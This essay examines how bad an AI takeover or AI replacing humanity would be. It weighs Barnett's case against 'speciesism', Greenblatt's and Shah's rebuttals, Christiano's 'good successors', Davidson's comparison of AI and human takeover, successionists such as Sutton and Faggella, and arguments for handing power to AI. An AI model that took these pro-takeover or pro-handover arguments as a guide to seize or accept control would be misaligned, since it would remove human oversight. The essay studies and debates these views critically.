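One of the summit's respondents suggested that losing control need not make the future bad. If so, *L* could be far smaller for an AI takeover than for an asteroid that kills everybody, even if the takeover also leaves no humans alive. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued for a similar view in 2024 and 2025. He was writing for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think AI is dangerous enough to justify delaying it, even if the delay greatly harms people now alive, and Barnett thinks their reasoning doesn't support that.

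### Astronomical waste

According to Barnett, the case for delay gets its force from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the fact that stars are burning unused energy that could support people with good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10^13 stars. With ten billion people around each, it could hold 10^23 people, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Minds running on computers could be far more numerous. Bostrom estimated that one star could power 10^42 calculations a second and that a human brain performs about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds and each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives.

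Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should care about safety, even though the reasoning above sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the stars stay useful for a billion years and their energy drains away at a steady rate, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of that energy, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that estimate, a ten-year pause in AI development looks like a very small loss.

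The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from settling the stars late. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use it to mean the loss from never settling them, or from settling them badly.

Bostrom defines an existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention human beings. AI systems that people built would presumably count as such life, so the dispute between Barnett and the critics is over whether those systems would squander most of the future's potential value.

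### Barnett's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The usual case for delaying AI relies on astronomical waste, which makes a small cut in existential risk worth more than almost any cost to people now alive.
- An asteroid would end civilisation, but AI systems that took over would keep one running and might spread it across the galaxy.
- Total utilitarianism counts wellbeing whoever has it, so it doesn't favour humans as such.
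- So anyone who treats an AI takeover like an asteroid must either show that the AI-run future would contain much less wellbeing or admit to a preference for the human species.

Barnett thinks most advocates of delaying AI prefer humans over AI without noticing, and calls this preference speciesist. Every generation dies and leaves the world to strangers whose values it can't control, and Barnett thinks being replaced by AI might not be far worse.

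Barnett agrees that everyone dying would be terrible for the people who died. Barnett also accepts that a total utilitarian would have a sound reason to prevent a takeover if the AI systems would be unconscious or would cause immense suffering, but says that people who want delay rarely offer evidence for either. Barnett supports technical alignment research for the sake of people now alive, but opposes a long pause, partly because faster AI might cure diseases in time to save them. Barnett put the chance that alignment work does more harm than good by total utilitarian standards alone at above 30%, and perhaps above 40%.

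The premise about the usual case for delay is a claim about what people believe, which Barnett based on conversations and on reading their posts. It probably fits many effective altruists, but it doesn't fit a parent who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing their children, since that parent can favour delay without considering distant galaxies.

The comparison with an asteroid is weaker than it looks. One reader who broadly agreed with Barnett pointed out that many people who fear a takeover picture a single powerful optimiser with no conscious experience, not a civilisation. That would leave the universe as empty of experience as an asteroid would. The outcome could even be worse. Someone replying to an earlier essay on the subject noted that an AI expanding without limit would take the stars that a dead Earth would leave free for any other civilisation that might arise. That would be a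 serious loss if aliens with worthwhile lives are at all likely.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious. Barnett thinks they probably would be. Octopuses seem to be conscious although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness arises fairly easily in clever animals. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could copy. The AI systems' goals needn't be noble either. Barnett sees no contradiction in a civilisation that enjoys making paperclips, much as some people enjoy owning an expensive watch, even though an AI that turns everything into paperclips is the standard example of a worthless one.

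Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was less sure that AI systems would have feelings. Pleasure and pain seem to help animals learn while they act. In current AI systems, learning mostly happens in a separate process that adjusts the network. The network never receives the reward as an input, so it has nothing to feel good or bad about in the ordinary sense. Shah gave roughly a 20% chance to some explanation of this kind, in which animals needed feelings to evolve but AI systems can be built without them, and stressed that the number was made up. Even a 20% chance would reduce the expected value of an AI-run future by only a fifth. The bigger disputes are about how conscious AI systems would use the resources of space.

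### Value on purpose and value by accident

Ryan Greenblatt thinks Barnett's 2024 essay mostly missed the point. A computer built to contain as much happiness as possible would presumably contain far more of it than one built to design cars, even if the minds designing the cars were conscious and content. So nearly all the value in the future would come from deliberate attempts to create it. On this view, it hardly matters whether the AI workforce enjoys its work. The future's value depends mainly on how much those who control the resources care about creating good lives, and how good they are at it.

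Barnett repeatedly pointed out that most humans aren't total utilitarians, but Greenblatt's argument doesn't require them to be. Suppose people with a tenth of the wealth want to create good lives and everyone else wants status. The status seekers may bid for land on Earth or for the prettiest stars, and sell their computing power cheaply. The altruists could then end up with most of the computing power, which they need to create good lives.

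Greenblatt also expects people's present habits to be a poor guide to what they will do if they live for millions of years, become much cleverer and think hard about what matters. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on views fairly close to Greenblatt's own, which are roughly utilitarian, and expects AI systems that seized power to have odd, specific goals left over from training. Greenblatt guesses that a future controlled by other humans would have 1/5 to 1/20 of the value of one controlled by Greenblatt after long reflection, and that a future controlled by AI systems would have 1/20 to 1/100. If we pair the two optimistic guesses and the two pessimistic ones, an AI-run future is worth a quarter or a fifth of a human-run one, respectively.

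Barnett answered that wellbeing doesn't require altruism, and that an AI that makes itself happy adds as much wellbeing as one that makes another AI happy. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so ten billion selfish humans would be a very inefficient way to use a galaxy. Barnett could agree and still argue that this point favors a future run by AI. Rich humans seem to want small families and many possessions, while AI systems might want to multiply, and total utilitarianism can prefer a vast population of modest means to a small rich one.

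Greenblatt's argument is weakest in its claim that people who reflect will converge on similar values. Barnett doesn't believe in moral facts that exist independently of what anyone values, and sees no reason to expect such convergence. If reflection does make people's values converge, it might do the same for AI systems, since they learn from human writing. Greenblatt had reasons for expecting less of AI systems, but described the case for convergence as a set of broad intuitions and some vague history. The point about deliberate effort is much stronger, and it holds whichever side is right about reflection. It shifts the argument from whether AI systems could be happy to what they would want, and neither writer had much evidence about that.

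Greenblatt and Barnett may also have disagreed less than they seemed to. In an earlier exchange, Greenblatt valued a future run by AI systems that had seized power at 10% to 30% of a human-run one. Barnett valued unaligned AI arriving the next day at 15% of aligned AI arriving the next day. Barnett's figure is an overall judgement that includes attachment to people now alive, so it doesn't contradict the claim that total utilitarians should be roughly neutral. But the exchange shows that the two disagreed more about delay than about takeover. Barnett rated aligned AI arriving after a century's delay at only 50% on the same scale, because most of the people and communities Barnett cares about would be gone by then. By Bostrom's reckoning, a total utilitarian would lose almost no value from such a delay.

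### Drawing values out of a hat

Shah used a simple model to show why resampling values should worry anyone who holds values. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, all of which use moral ideas that humans would recognise. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including Shah's. If an aligned AI weights the human sets equally, Shah's values get 1/1,000 of the influence.

Suppose an unaligned AI instead draws *S* sets of values at random from the same million. The chance that Shah's set is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets 1/*S* of the influence. Its expected influence is the product of the two, which is 1/1,000,000 however many sets the AI draws. Shah's values therefore have a thousand times as much expected influence under human control. The same holds for total utilitarianism, since we know that some humans are total utilitarians.

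Barnett objected that this argument would also apply to the next generation of humans, who will have values of their own. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, so human values have already drifted a long way. Shah agreed that drift would be bad but expected to have far more in common with future humans, who will share much of the same background, than with AI systems.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the AI draws from all million sets. Companies train AI systems on human writing, so the AI might end up with the same 1,000 sets as humanity. If there is a 50% chance of this, and the AI otherwise draws at random, the expected influence of Shah's values is about 1/2,000, and human control is only twice as good rather than a thousand times as good. The model is useful for showing that a random draw would be very bad, but estimating how far AI values are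 from a random draw requires other evidence.

Barnett hoped that utilitarian ideas were simple enough for many kinds of mind to reach them. If so, the rarity of utilitarians among humans would be no reason to expect even fewer among AI systems. Shah thought that humans arrive at utilitarianism partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that AI systems might lack some of these. An AI with no utilitarian intuitions wouldn't become utilitarian just because it also lacked the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the wish to leave wilderness alone.

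Late in the exchange, Barnett and Shah found that they had been imagining different AI systems. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean the AI that companies would build if all alignment researchers quit. Companies would still train it to be helpful and polite, and its goals would differ from theirs in roughly the way an employee's do. Shah replied that this sounded like fairly successful alignment. It is easier to believe that a future run by such an AI would have high value, but such an AI is also unlikely to take over. The value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be under the systems that actually take over, and those are likely to be worse than the average system.

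### Why not prefer humans?

Other critics saw nothing wrong with the preference Barnett had exposed. One said they valued human civilisation and were happy to admit that they would rather it continued than have an AI kill everyone and build another. Another argued that people can only judge the future by the values they hold. This critic added that our descendants will share our genes and much of our culture, so they are more likely to care about the same things, and that we have obligations to them that we don't have to machines.

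Barnett asked critics of this sort whose values they meant, since "human values" covers the values of people who disagree about almost everything. The argument sounds much worse if we replace the phrase with "North American values". One critic replied that Barnett had merely drawn an arbitrary line a little further out, and asked why rocks and plants shouldn't count. Barnett agreed that no line is objectively correct, but answered that utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have drawn it around beings with feelings or preferences.

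By this point the critics had mostly conceded Barnett's point that someone who values the human species for its own sake can consistently want a long delay but can't claim that impartial utilitarianism requires it. A person who was never a utilitarian gives up little by conceding this.

Barnett also suspects that few people care much about the human species. Suppose everyone alive could have another hundred years in utopia, then die painlessly and leave the world to sentient aliens. Or they could have two hellish years, then die in pain and leave it to a new set of humans. Barnett expects most people to choose the aliens. They probably would, but the options differ in how the living fare as well as in who comes next. A fairer test would give the living the same lives in both cases and vary only who inherits the world. The experiments by Schubert and colleagues support Barnett's guess somewhat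 better, since most participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad unless prompted.

### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano addressed the same problem in a 2018 essay about when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He separated two properties that people easily confuse. An AI might deserve moral concern because it can suffer or flourish, and it might want things that would make the universe good. A conscious AI could have the first property without the second, in which case we should treat it kindly but not give it control of the future.

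Christiano gave the example of an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising profit, or some leftover version of profit. People who expect AI to flourish wonderfully usually think of it as a child, and Christiano thought it was just as accurate to compare it to a corporation. He also worried that companies will learn to make AI systems seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts whether those systems should run the world looks like a moral monster.

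He didn't conclude that every unaligned AI would be bad. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a future run by a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as a future with aligned AI.

To show that being unaligned doesn't by itself make an AI a bad successor, Christiano imagined programmers who evolve a whole civilisation inside a simulated Earth and then give it the real one. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would swap homes, and none would have to run the 10% risk. Selfish civilisations could cheat by keeping their own planet and accepting somebody else's. So the programmers would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others, and give control only to those who would. Christiano offered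 this only as an illustration, and called it hopelessly impractical and completely insane.

Forced to guess, he said that unaligned AI might recover 25% of the value that humanity would lose by building it, and that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He still wanted to build aligned AI, because humans could then choose to hand over control later, a decision they couldn't reverse. A reader put the same point to Barnett, who answered that keeping this option is valuable only if humans would use it well.

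### Takeover by a person

The arguments above compare AI rule with a future in which humanity as a whole keeps control, but a person or small group might instead use AI to seize power. In January 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, compared AI rule with this outcome in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, and leaned towards the view in the title.

Davidson thinks today's AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness when they could get away with it, whereas companies can watch an AI throughout training and reward it for behaving well. But the right comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a human who has, and both are likely to be worse than average.

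If an AI takes over, the attempt to make it accept human control has failed. Davidson thinks the attempt to give it decent values may still have partly worked, since an AI could care about people and be unwilling to take orders from them. Seizing the world suggests that a human is narcissistic or worse, and a human dictator might be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI with strange goals wouldn't be. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a dictator who listened to AI advisers could avoid them too.

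Davidson's biggest caveat is that companies increasingly train AI systems on automatically graded tasks, such as writing software, which reward getting things done and not kindness. An AI shaped by this training might waste large parts of the future, although Davidson would still expect it to create a lot of value.

Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, where the argument first appeared, criticized it on several grounds. Evan Hubinger thought the argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if alignment is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely a takeover is (*p*) and how bad the AI's values would make it (*L*). If Hubinger is right, *p* and *L* rise together, and a person who thinks a takeover is likely shouldn't borrow an estimate of its badness from someone who thinks it is unlikely.

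Another reader doubted that AI goals would be recognisably human. Researchers have often found that a system learned the wrong thing, such as spotting rulers instead of tumours, and these mistakes may get harder to interpret as systems get more complex. The same reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since hardly any competent human wants everyone dead. The reader added that people under a dictator can hope to win their freedom back. A reply pointed out that past conquerors needed other people, while one with advanced AI could replace them with machines. This weakens the argument about extinction more than the one about regaining freedom. The second argument seems the best objection to Davidson as long as anyone is left to rebel, but it fails if a dictator could use AI to rule forever.

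The comparison matters because the same measure can make one kind of takeover less likely and the other more likely. In the earlier example, a good future was worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship 20. Christiano's guess would put an AI-run future at 25. Making AI more obedient then does slight harm if it only turns AI takeovers into dictatorships, since each percentage point of probability shifted this way lowers expected value by 0.05. Each point shifted from an AI takeover to a good future raises it by 0.75. Someone who accepts these numbers should want more obedient AI only if more than about one-sixteenth of the probability it shifts goes to good futures.

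### How much the percentage matters

The table uses Lifland's estimate from the start, in which *p* is 10% and the effort removes 1% of it. The other assumptions are that a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, and that a human-run future would contain 10^24 lives. The table shows how much the effort would achieve, in human lives, if an AI-run future is worth 0%, 50% or 100% of the human-run one.

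| Moral view | AI future worth 0% | Worth 50% | Worth 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 10^21 | 5 × 10^20 | 8 million |
| Person-affecting, counting people now alive | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| Values the human species for its own sake | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^21 |

The third row shows the view that gives full weight to future humans and none to AI systems. Its figures don't change across the columns, because on that view it doesn't matter how well the AI systems would live. The person-affecting figures don't change either, since the same people die in every column.

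The middle column assumes that an AI-run future is half as good as ours. For a total utilitarian, preventing a takeover is then worth half as much as preventing an equally likely asteroid strike, but still vastly more than handing out bednets. Its priority barely changes at Christiano's 25%, or anywhere in Greenblatt's range of 10% to 30%. At exactly 100%, only the deaths of people now alive count, and the total utilitarian pays $375 a life, the same as someone who doesn't care about the future.

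By Bostrom's estimate, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of 10 million years to cut the risk by one percentage point. If an AI-run future is half as good as a human-run one, that falls to 5 million years. It falls to ten years only if the AI-run future is 99.9999% as good. A total utilitarian who rejects a ten-year pause that would cut the risk by a point has to think that an AI-run future would be at least that good on average, or that the pause would do serious harm in other ways.

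Barnett thinks the average could be that high because AI systems might do better than humans. Suppose their future is equally likely to be worth 20% or 180% of ours. The average is 100%, so a total utilitarian who had to choose immediately could base the choice only on the deaths of people now alive. But finding out which value is correct before choosing would be very valuable, because if humans kept control until they knew and handed over only in the good case, the average would rise to 140%.

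Barnett doubts that humans would use their control as a utilitarian would like, and they might well refuse to hand it over to AI. But if there were even a 10% chance that they would agree in the good case, waiting would add 4% of the value of a human-run future, or 4 × 10^22 lives. That gain would be cancelled if waiting also raised the risk of losing the whole future to some other catastrophe by four percentage points.

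## People who would welcome AI successors

Barnett doubted that a total utilitarian had much reason to mind an AI takeover, but still wanted to protect people alive today. Others would be content to see AI replace humanity, and some would be pleased. Journalists have started calling them successionists. Many of them consider replacement likely and a few consider it certain, so a low *p* doesn't explain their lack of interest in preventing it.

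### Offspring, descendants and worthy successors

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training AI by reward, said in 2023 that we should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings gain resources and power. He added that people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

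Only that last remark is about badness. The four reasons are about *p* and *f*, because if nobody can stop succession, trying to stop it is wasted effort however terrible it would be. The fourth reason is the weakest, since the most intelligent people mostly don't run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four are right, people might still influence when succession happens and what the successors are like, just as medicine can delay death without making it avoidable.

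The economist Robin Hanson thinks of AI systems as a kind of descendant. Our human descendants will also differ from us, hold values we might dislike and take our place, so he suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Because birth rates are falling, he also doubts that modern culture is adaptive, meaning that its habits help it survive and spread. Someone who starts from this concern will ask whether our successors can last, and may not care much whether they share our present values. But we also need to judge whether what survives is good, since bacteria are extremely adaptive and so, presumably, is Christiano's automated PepsiCo.

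Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, proposes a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer that it, not humanity, decide the future of life. It must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value that we can't imagine. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), writing as a former believer, sums up Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

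In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended on condition of naming only the keynote speakers, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He didn't want to tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

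Samuel says that this is not a fringe view and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and said that AI should be just a tool. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but doesn't think the position is common.

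Famous people's remarks are also hard to interpret. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace us. They may well be right, but someone who expected humans to travel to the stars alongside the AI could have written the same sentence.

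### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017. It runs roughly as follows:

- If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
- Replacing our species with something better may be one way to do it.
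- Before very long, we will plausibly be able to make artificial creatures with whatever bodies and minds we choose.
- So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

Most people would accept the first premise if it were about their grandchildren, but here the "future generations" are creatures who will exist only if we decide to make them. On a person-affecting view, their happiness gives us no reason to create them. The loss to us may not be small either. Even if the last generation simply had no children and nobody died early, many people would consider never having a family one of the greatest sacrifices anyone could ask of them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do would also lose its point if we knew humanity was about to end.

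The second premise depends on a shortage of room. Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion humans at a welfare level of 5 or ten billion artificial creatures at 9. Replacing the humans raises total welfare from 50 billion to 90 billion, so a total utilitarian should favour it. But the artificial creatures don't have to live here. By Bostrom's count, the Virgo Supercluster has ten trillion stars, so humans could keep one and leave the rest to the artificial creatures. If the artificial creatures can reach those stars, almost all of the gain is possible without anybody's extinction. Shiller's conclusion is most plausible if settling space is impossible or very slow.

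The third premise requires us to know how to make a creature whose life goes well, not just one that behaves as if it does. If the artificial creatures have no experiences, the exchange leaves a total of zero. In the example above, replacement has the higher expected value only if the chance that they are conscious is more than five in nine, about 56%. Since nobody could reverse the exchange, it would also be worth waiting to find out whether they are conscious.

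### Going extinct and being extinct

Shiller's proposal sounds monstrous partly because "extinction" makes most people think of a massacre. The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the successionists' fiercest critics, distinguishes *going* extinct, the process by which the last people disappear, from *being* extinct, the state that follows, much as we distinguish dying from being dead.

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction is bad if it involves suffering or early death. Torres leans towards what they call an equivalence view, which holds that nothing else about extinction is bad. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what would be lost afterwards, such as future happiness, art or the chance to finish scientific work. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, some because so much of human life is misery, though most oppose killing anyone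 to bring extinction about.

Torres compares these views by imagining a superintelligence that uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children. The species dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Successionists don't fit neatly into any of the three groups, because they disagree with others mainly about what counts as filling the gap. The table splits the further-loss view in two to show this.

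| What matters | Everyone dies violently | Nothing takes our place | Flourishing AI systems take our place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suffering and early deaths | Very bad | No further loss | No further loss |
| Future wellbeing, whoever has it | Very bad | Enormous further loss | Small further loss, or a gain |
| The human future for its own sake | Very bad | Enormous further loss | Enormous further loss |
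| Ending human misery | Very bad | An improvement | Depends on whether the AI systems suffer |

A successionist who wants as much wellbeing as possible belongs in the second row. They can be horrified by a massacre and by a dead planet, and would still be satisfied with the outcome in the last column. Most of their opponents belong in the third row. A debate about an asteroid would not reveal the disagreement between these two groups.

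People can also miss the disagreement because they define "human" differently. Greaves and MacAskill use the word to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. On that definition, AI systems could kill every person on Earth without causing human extinction, provided they counted as our descendants and mattered at least as much as we do. So two people could both promise to prevent "human extinction" while one of them was trying to build AI systems to replace biological humans.

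Torres also thinks the label "successionist" lets too many people escape criticism. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, says that many in Silicon Valley reject the label but still want posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves, with minds merged with machines or uploaded to them. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts that an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. After a long hesitation, Thiel said yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people's bodies and minds.

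How much is lost when a person merges with a machine depends on how much of the person is left. Merging may also not be realistic. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could have implanted some of them. For about ten years after a computer first beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects that a human brain wired to a superintelligence would add nothing either.

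### What would make a successor acceptable

Alexander can imagine either welcoming AI successors or opposing them. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and remember us fondly. In his pessimistic one, a mindless machine turns everything into paperclips. He would want successors to be conscious, to be separate individuals instead of one vast mind, and to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Any capable AI will study physics, because physics is useful for nearly every goal, but music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI built to pursue one goal efficiently might never develop it.

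Alexander's requirements differ from Faggella's, though both lists begin with consciousness. A single conscious mind that grew more powerful forever and never made a joke might satisfy Faggella but would presumably disappoint Alexander. A total utilitarian wouldn't insist on the individuals or the music unless they made somebody's life better.

Alexander would be uneasy even about successors with all these traits. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. They are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to fight back, and he doesn't think this makes us bigots, any more than Native Americans were bigots for not wanting colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, so he would be much more willing to accept successors who didn't take over by force.

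This is a good argument against being conquered, but it doesn't apply to Shiller's last generation, who die of old age. To object to that, one has to say that the absence of humans is itself a loss, as the AI researcher Nina Panickssery does. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she doesn't see why she should agree to it for the species.

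Her view allows for a lot of change. She doesn't object to chimpanzee-like ancestors gradually becoming human, because each generation came from the one before and could endorse it. She would see it differently if the chimps had farmed llamas, and the llamas had grown clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised the chimps and inherited the planet. She might even accept a perfect, very fast simulation of her own descendants' evolution, if everyone in it really lived.

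One reader replied that people also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents, which most of us try to suppress. The example shows that an instinct doesn't justify itself, so we should examine our preference for our own kind, but someone can do that and still keep it. The preference doesn't harm anyone the way revenge does, at least until there are AI systems whose interests conflict with ours.

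Panickssery also thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low. Her view is therefore the opposite of Sutton's on both probability and badness. She thinks AI replacing humanity would be dreadful but is unlikely, while he thinks it is certain and would be fine.

Another objection to voluntary succession is that hardly anyone has volunteered. AP-NORC found that a large majority of Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Consent is also difficult to define for a whole species. If 99% of people agreed to have no children, the other 1% could still have them, and humanity would go extinct only if somebody stopped them. A voluntary extinction would therefore have to be unanimous, or very nearly, and stay so for a lifetime. Anyone who says that humanity should choose to be replaced is either describing something that won't happen in practice or leaving out the coercion it would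 require.

### Handing over power and staying alive

Some people believe humans should cede control to AI but survive. Teslo calls this belief "handoverism" and found it much more common in San Francisco than enthusiasm for extinction. One person at a big AI lab said that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was the only one he could see and was better than everyone dying.

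Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post in Forethought's newsletter in June 2026, that we should aim to hand over to AI systems that think hard about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons. The post argues that such systems could be more virtuous than people, much better informed, and quick enough to deal with very fast technological change. It also argues that every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so fixing today's values in place would probably preserve some of ours. Bentham's Bulldog expects future minds to be mostly digital, and worries that humans may treat them as badly as they have treated other outsiders.

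According to the post, the handover should happen only if people have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and won't lock in whatever they currently value. The systems should also be far more intelligent than us and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

Much of the case rests on guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog expects that, if there are moral truths, a good handover would produce a world arranged according to them. A world run by a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of that value, and a world in which humans muddle along would have less than a tenth of the compromise's. If the best world is worth 100, continued human control is worth at most 1. A handover with a 10% chance of the best world and a 90% chance of nothing valuable would be worth 10,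 so it would beat human control. These numbers would justify a very reckless handover, which the post's own conditions forbid. Someone who thought human control was worth 50 would need a better than even chance of the best world to prefer a handover.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that handing power to AI systems takes away people's votes by saying that we already hand power to elected representatives. But voters may be unable to dismiss a superintelligence that controls the legal system, as they can dismiss a representative. The post's better answer is that if digital minds matter, denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than sharing power would. But if digital minds can vote, anyone who can copy one a billion times can win any election. The post also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the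 rest of space. If someone could make the AI systems keep to it, this would meet most of the objections that aren't about the rest of space.

Five months later the question became a public quarrel. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, for instance, he had told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

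Anthropic disputed this account. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In a post the same day, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report conflated letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the post didn't address his earlier remarks on the topic, although Castro says he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

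Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dario Amodei of Anthropic accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

The reported view and the denial could both be accurate, because some employees may believe what their chief executive rejects. The February remark also fits the distinction he drew in November, if he was thinking of things like self-driving cars. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams cites Teslo's estimate, based on impression rather than a poll, that 30–40% of the AI safety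 community supports a handover.

The phrase "will, and in many cases should" combines a forecast with a value judgement. Someone who expects humans to lose control may dread it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that this expectation was extremely common in AI safety circles and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Counting everyone who expects a handover would greatly overstate the number who want one.

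People also disagree about tractability here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligence. If that is right, a company that promises human control while building superintelligence doesn't know how to keep its promise.

### Evidence that could change their minds

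Better forecasts of whether replacement will happen would not resolve the disagreement with people who think it would be good. For them *L*, the badness of replacement, is negative, so the product *p* × *L* × *f* is negative too, and preventing replacement would do harm. Convincing them that replacement is nine times as likely as they had thought would give them nine times as much reason to oppose prevention.

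Evidence about the successors could change whether replacement is good or bad. In the example of the crowded Earth, as long as nobody dies early, replacement is a gain if the artificial creatures have more than a 56% chance of being conscious and a loss if they have less. Faggella would have to call an unconscious successor unworthy by his own standard. The researcher who was content for the human spirit to live on in training data might not care whether the successors are conscious, and Panickssery would object to replacement even if they were certain to be.

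It would also help to know what goals powerful AI systems would pursue when nobody is correcting them, and whether they would accommodate people who don't want to be replaced. Researchers can study some of this by testing models. Consciousness will be harder to study. Asking a system about its feelings will not be enough, because a system trained on human writing can describe joy and grief whether or not it feels them.

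## Bostrom on when to build superintelligence: accepting high risk for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that building superintelligence could often be worth a high risk of killing all of them. Successionists, by contrast, would accept the end of humanity for the sake of what comes after it. Bostrom's earlier work on astronomical waste, which counted future generations, persuaded many people to put safety before speed.

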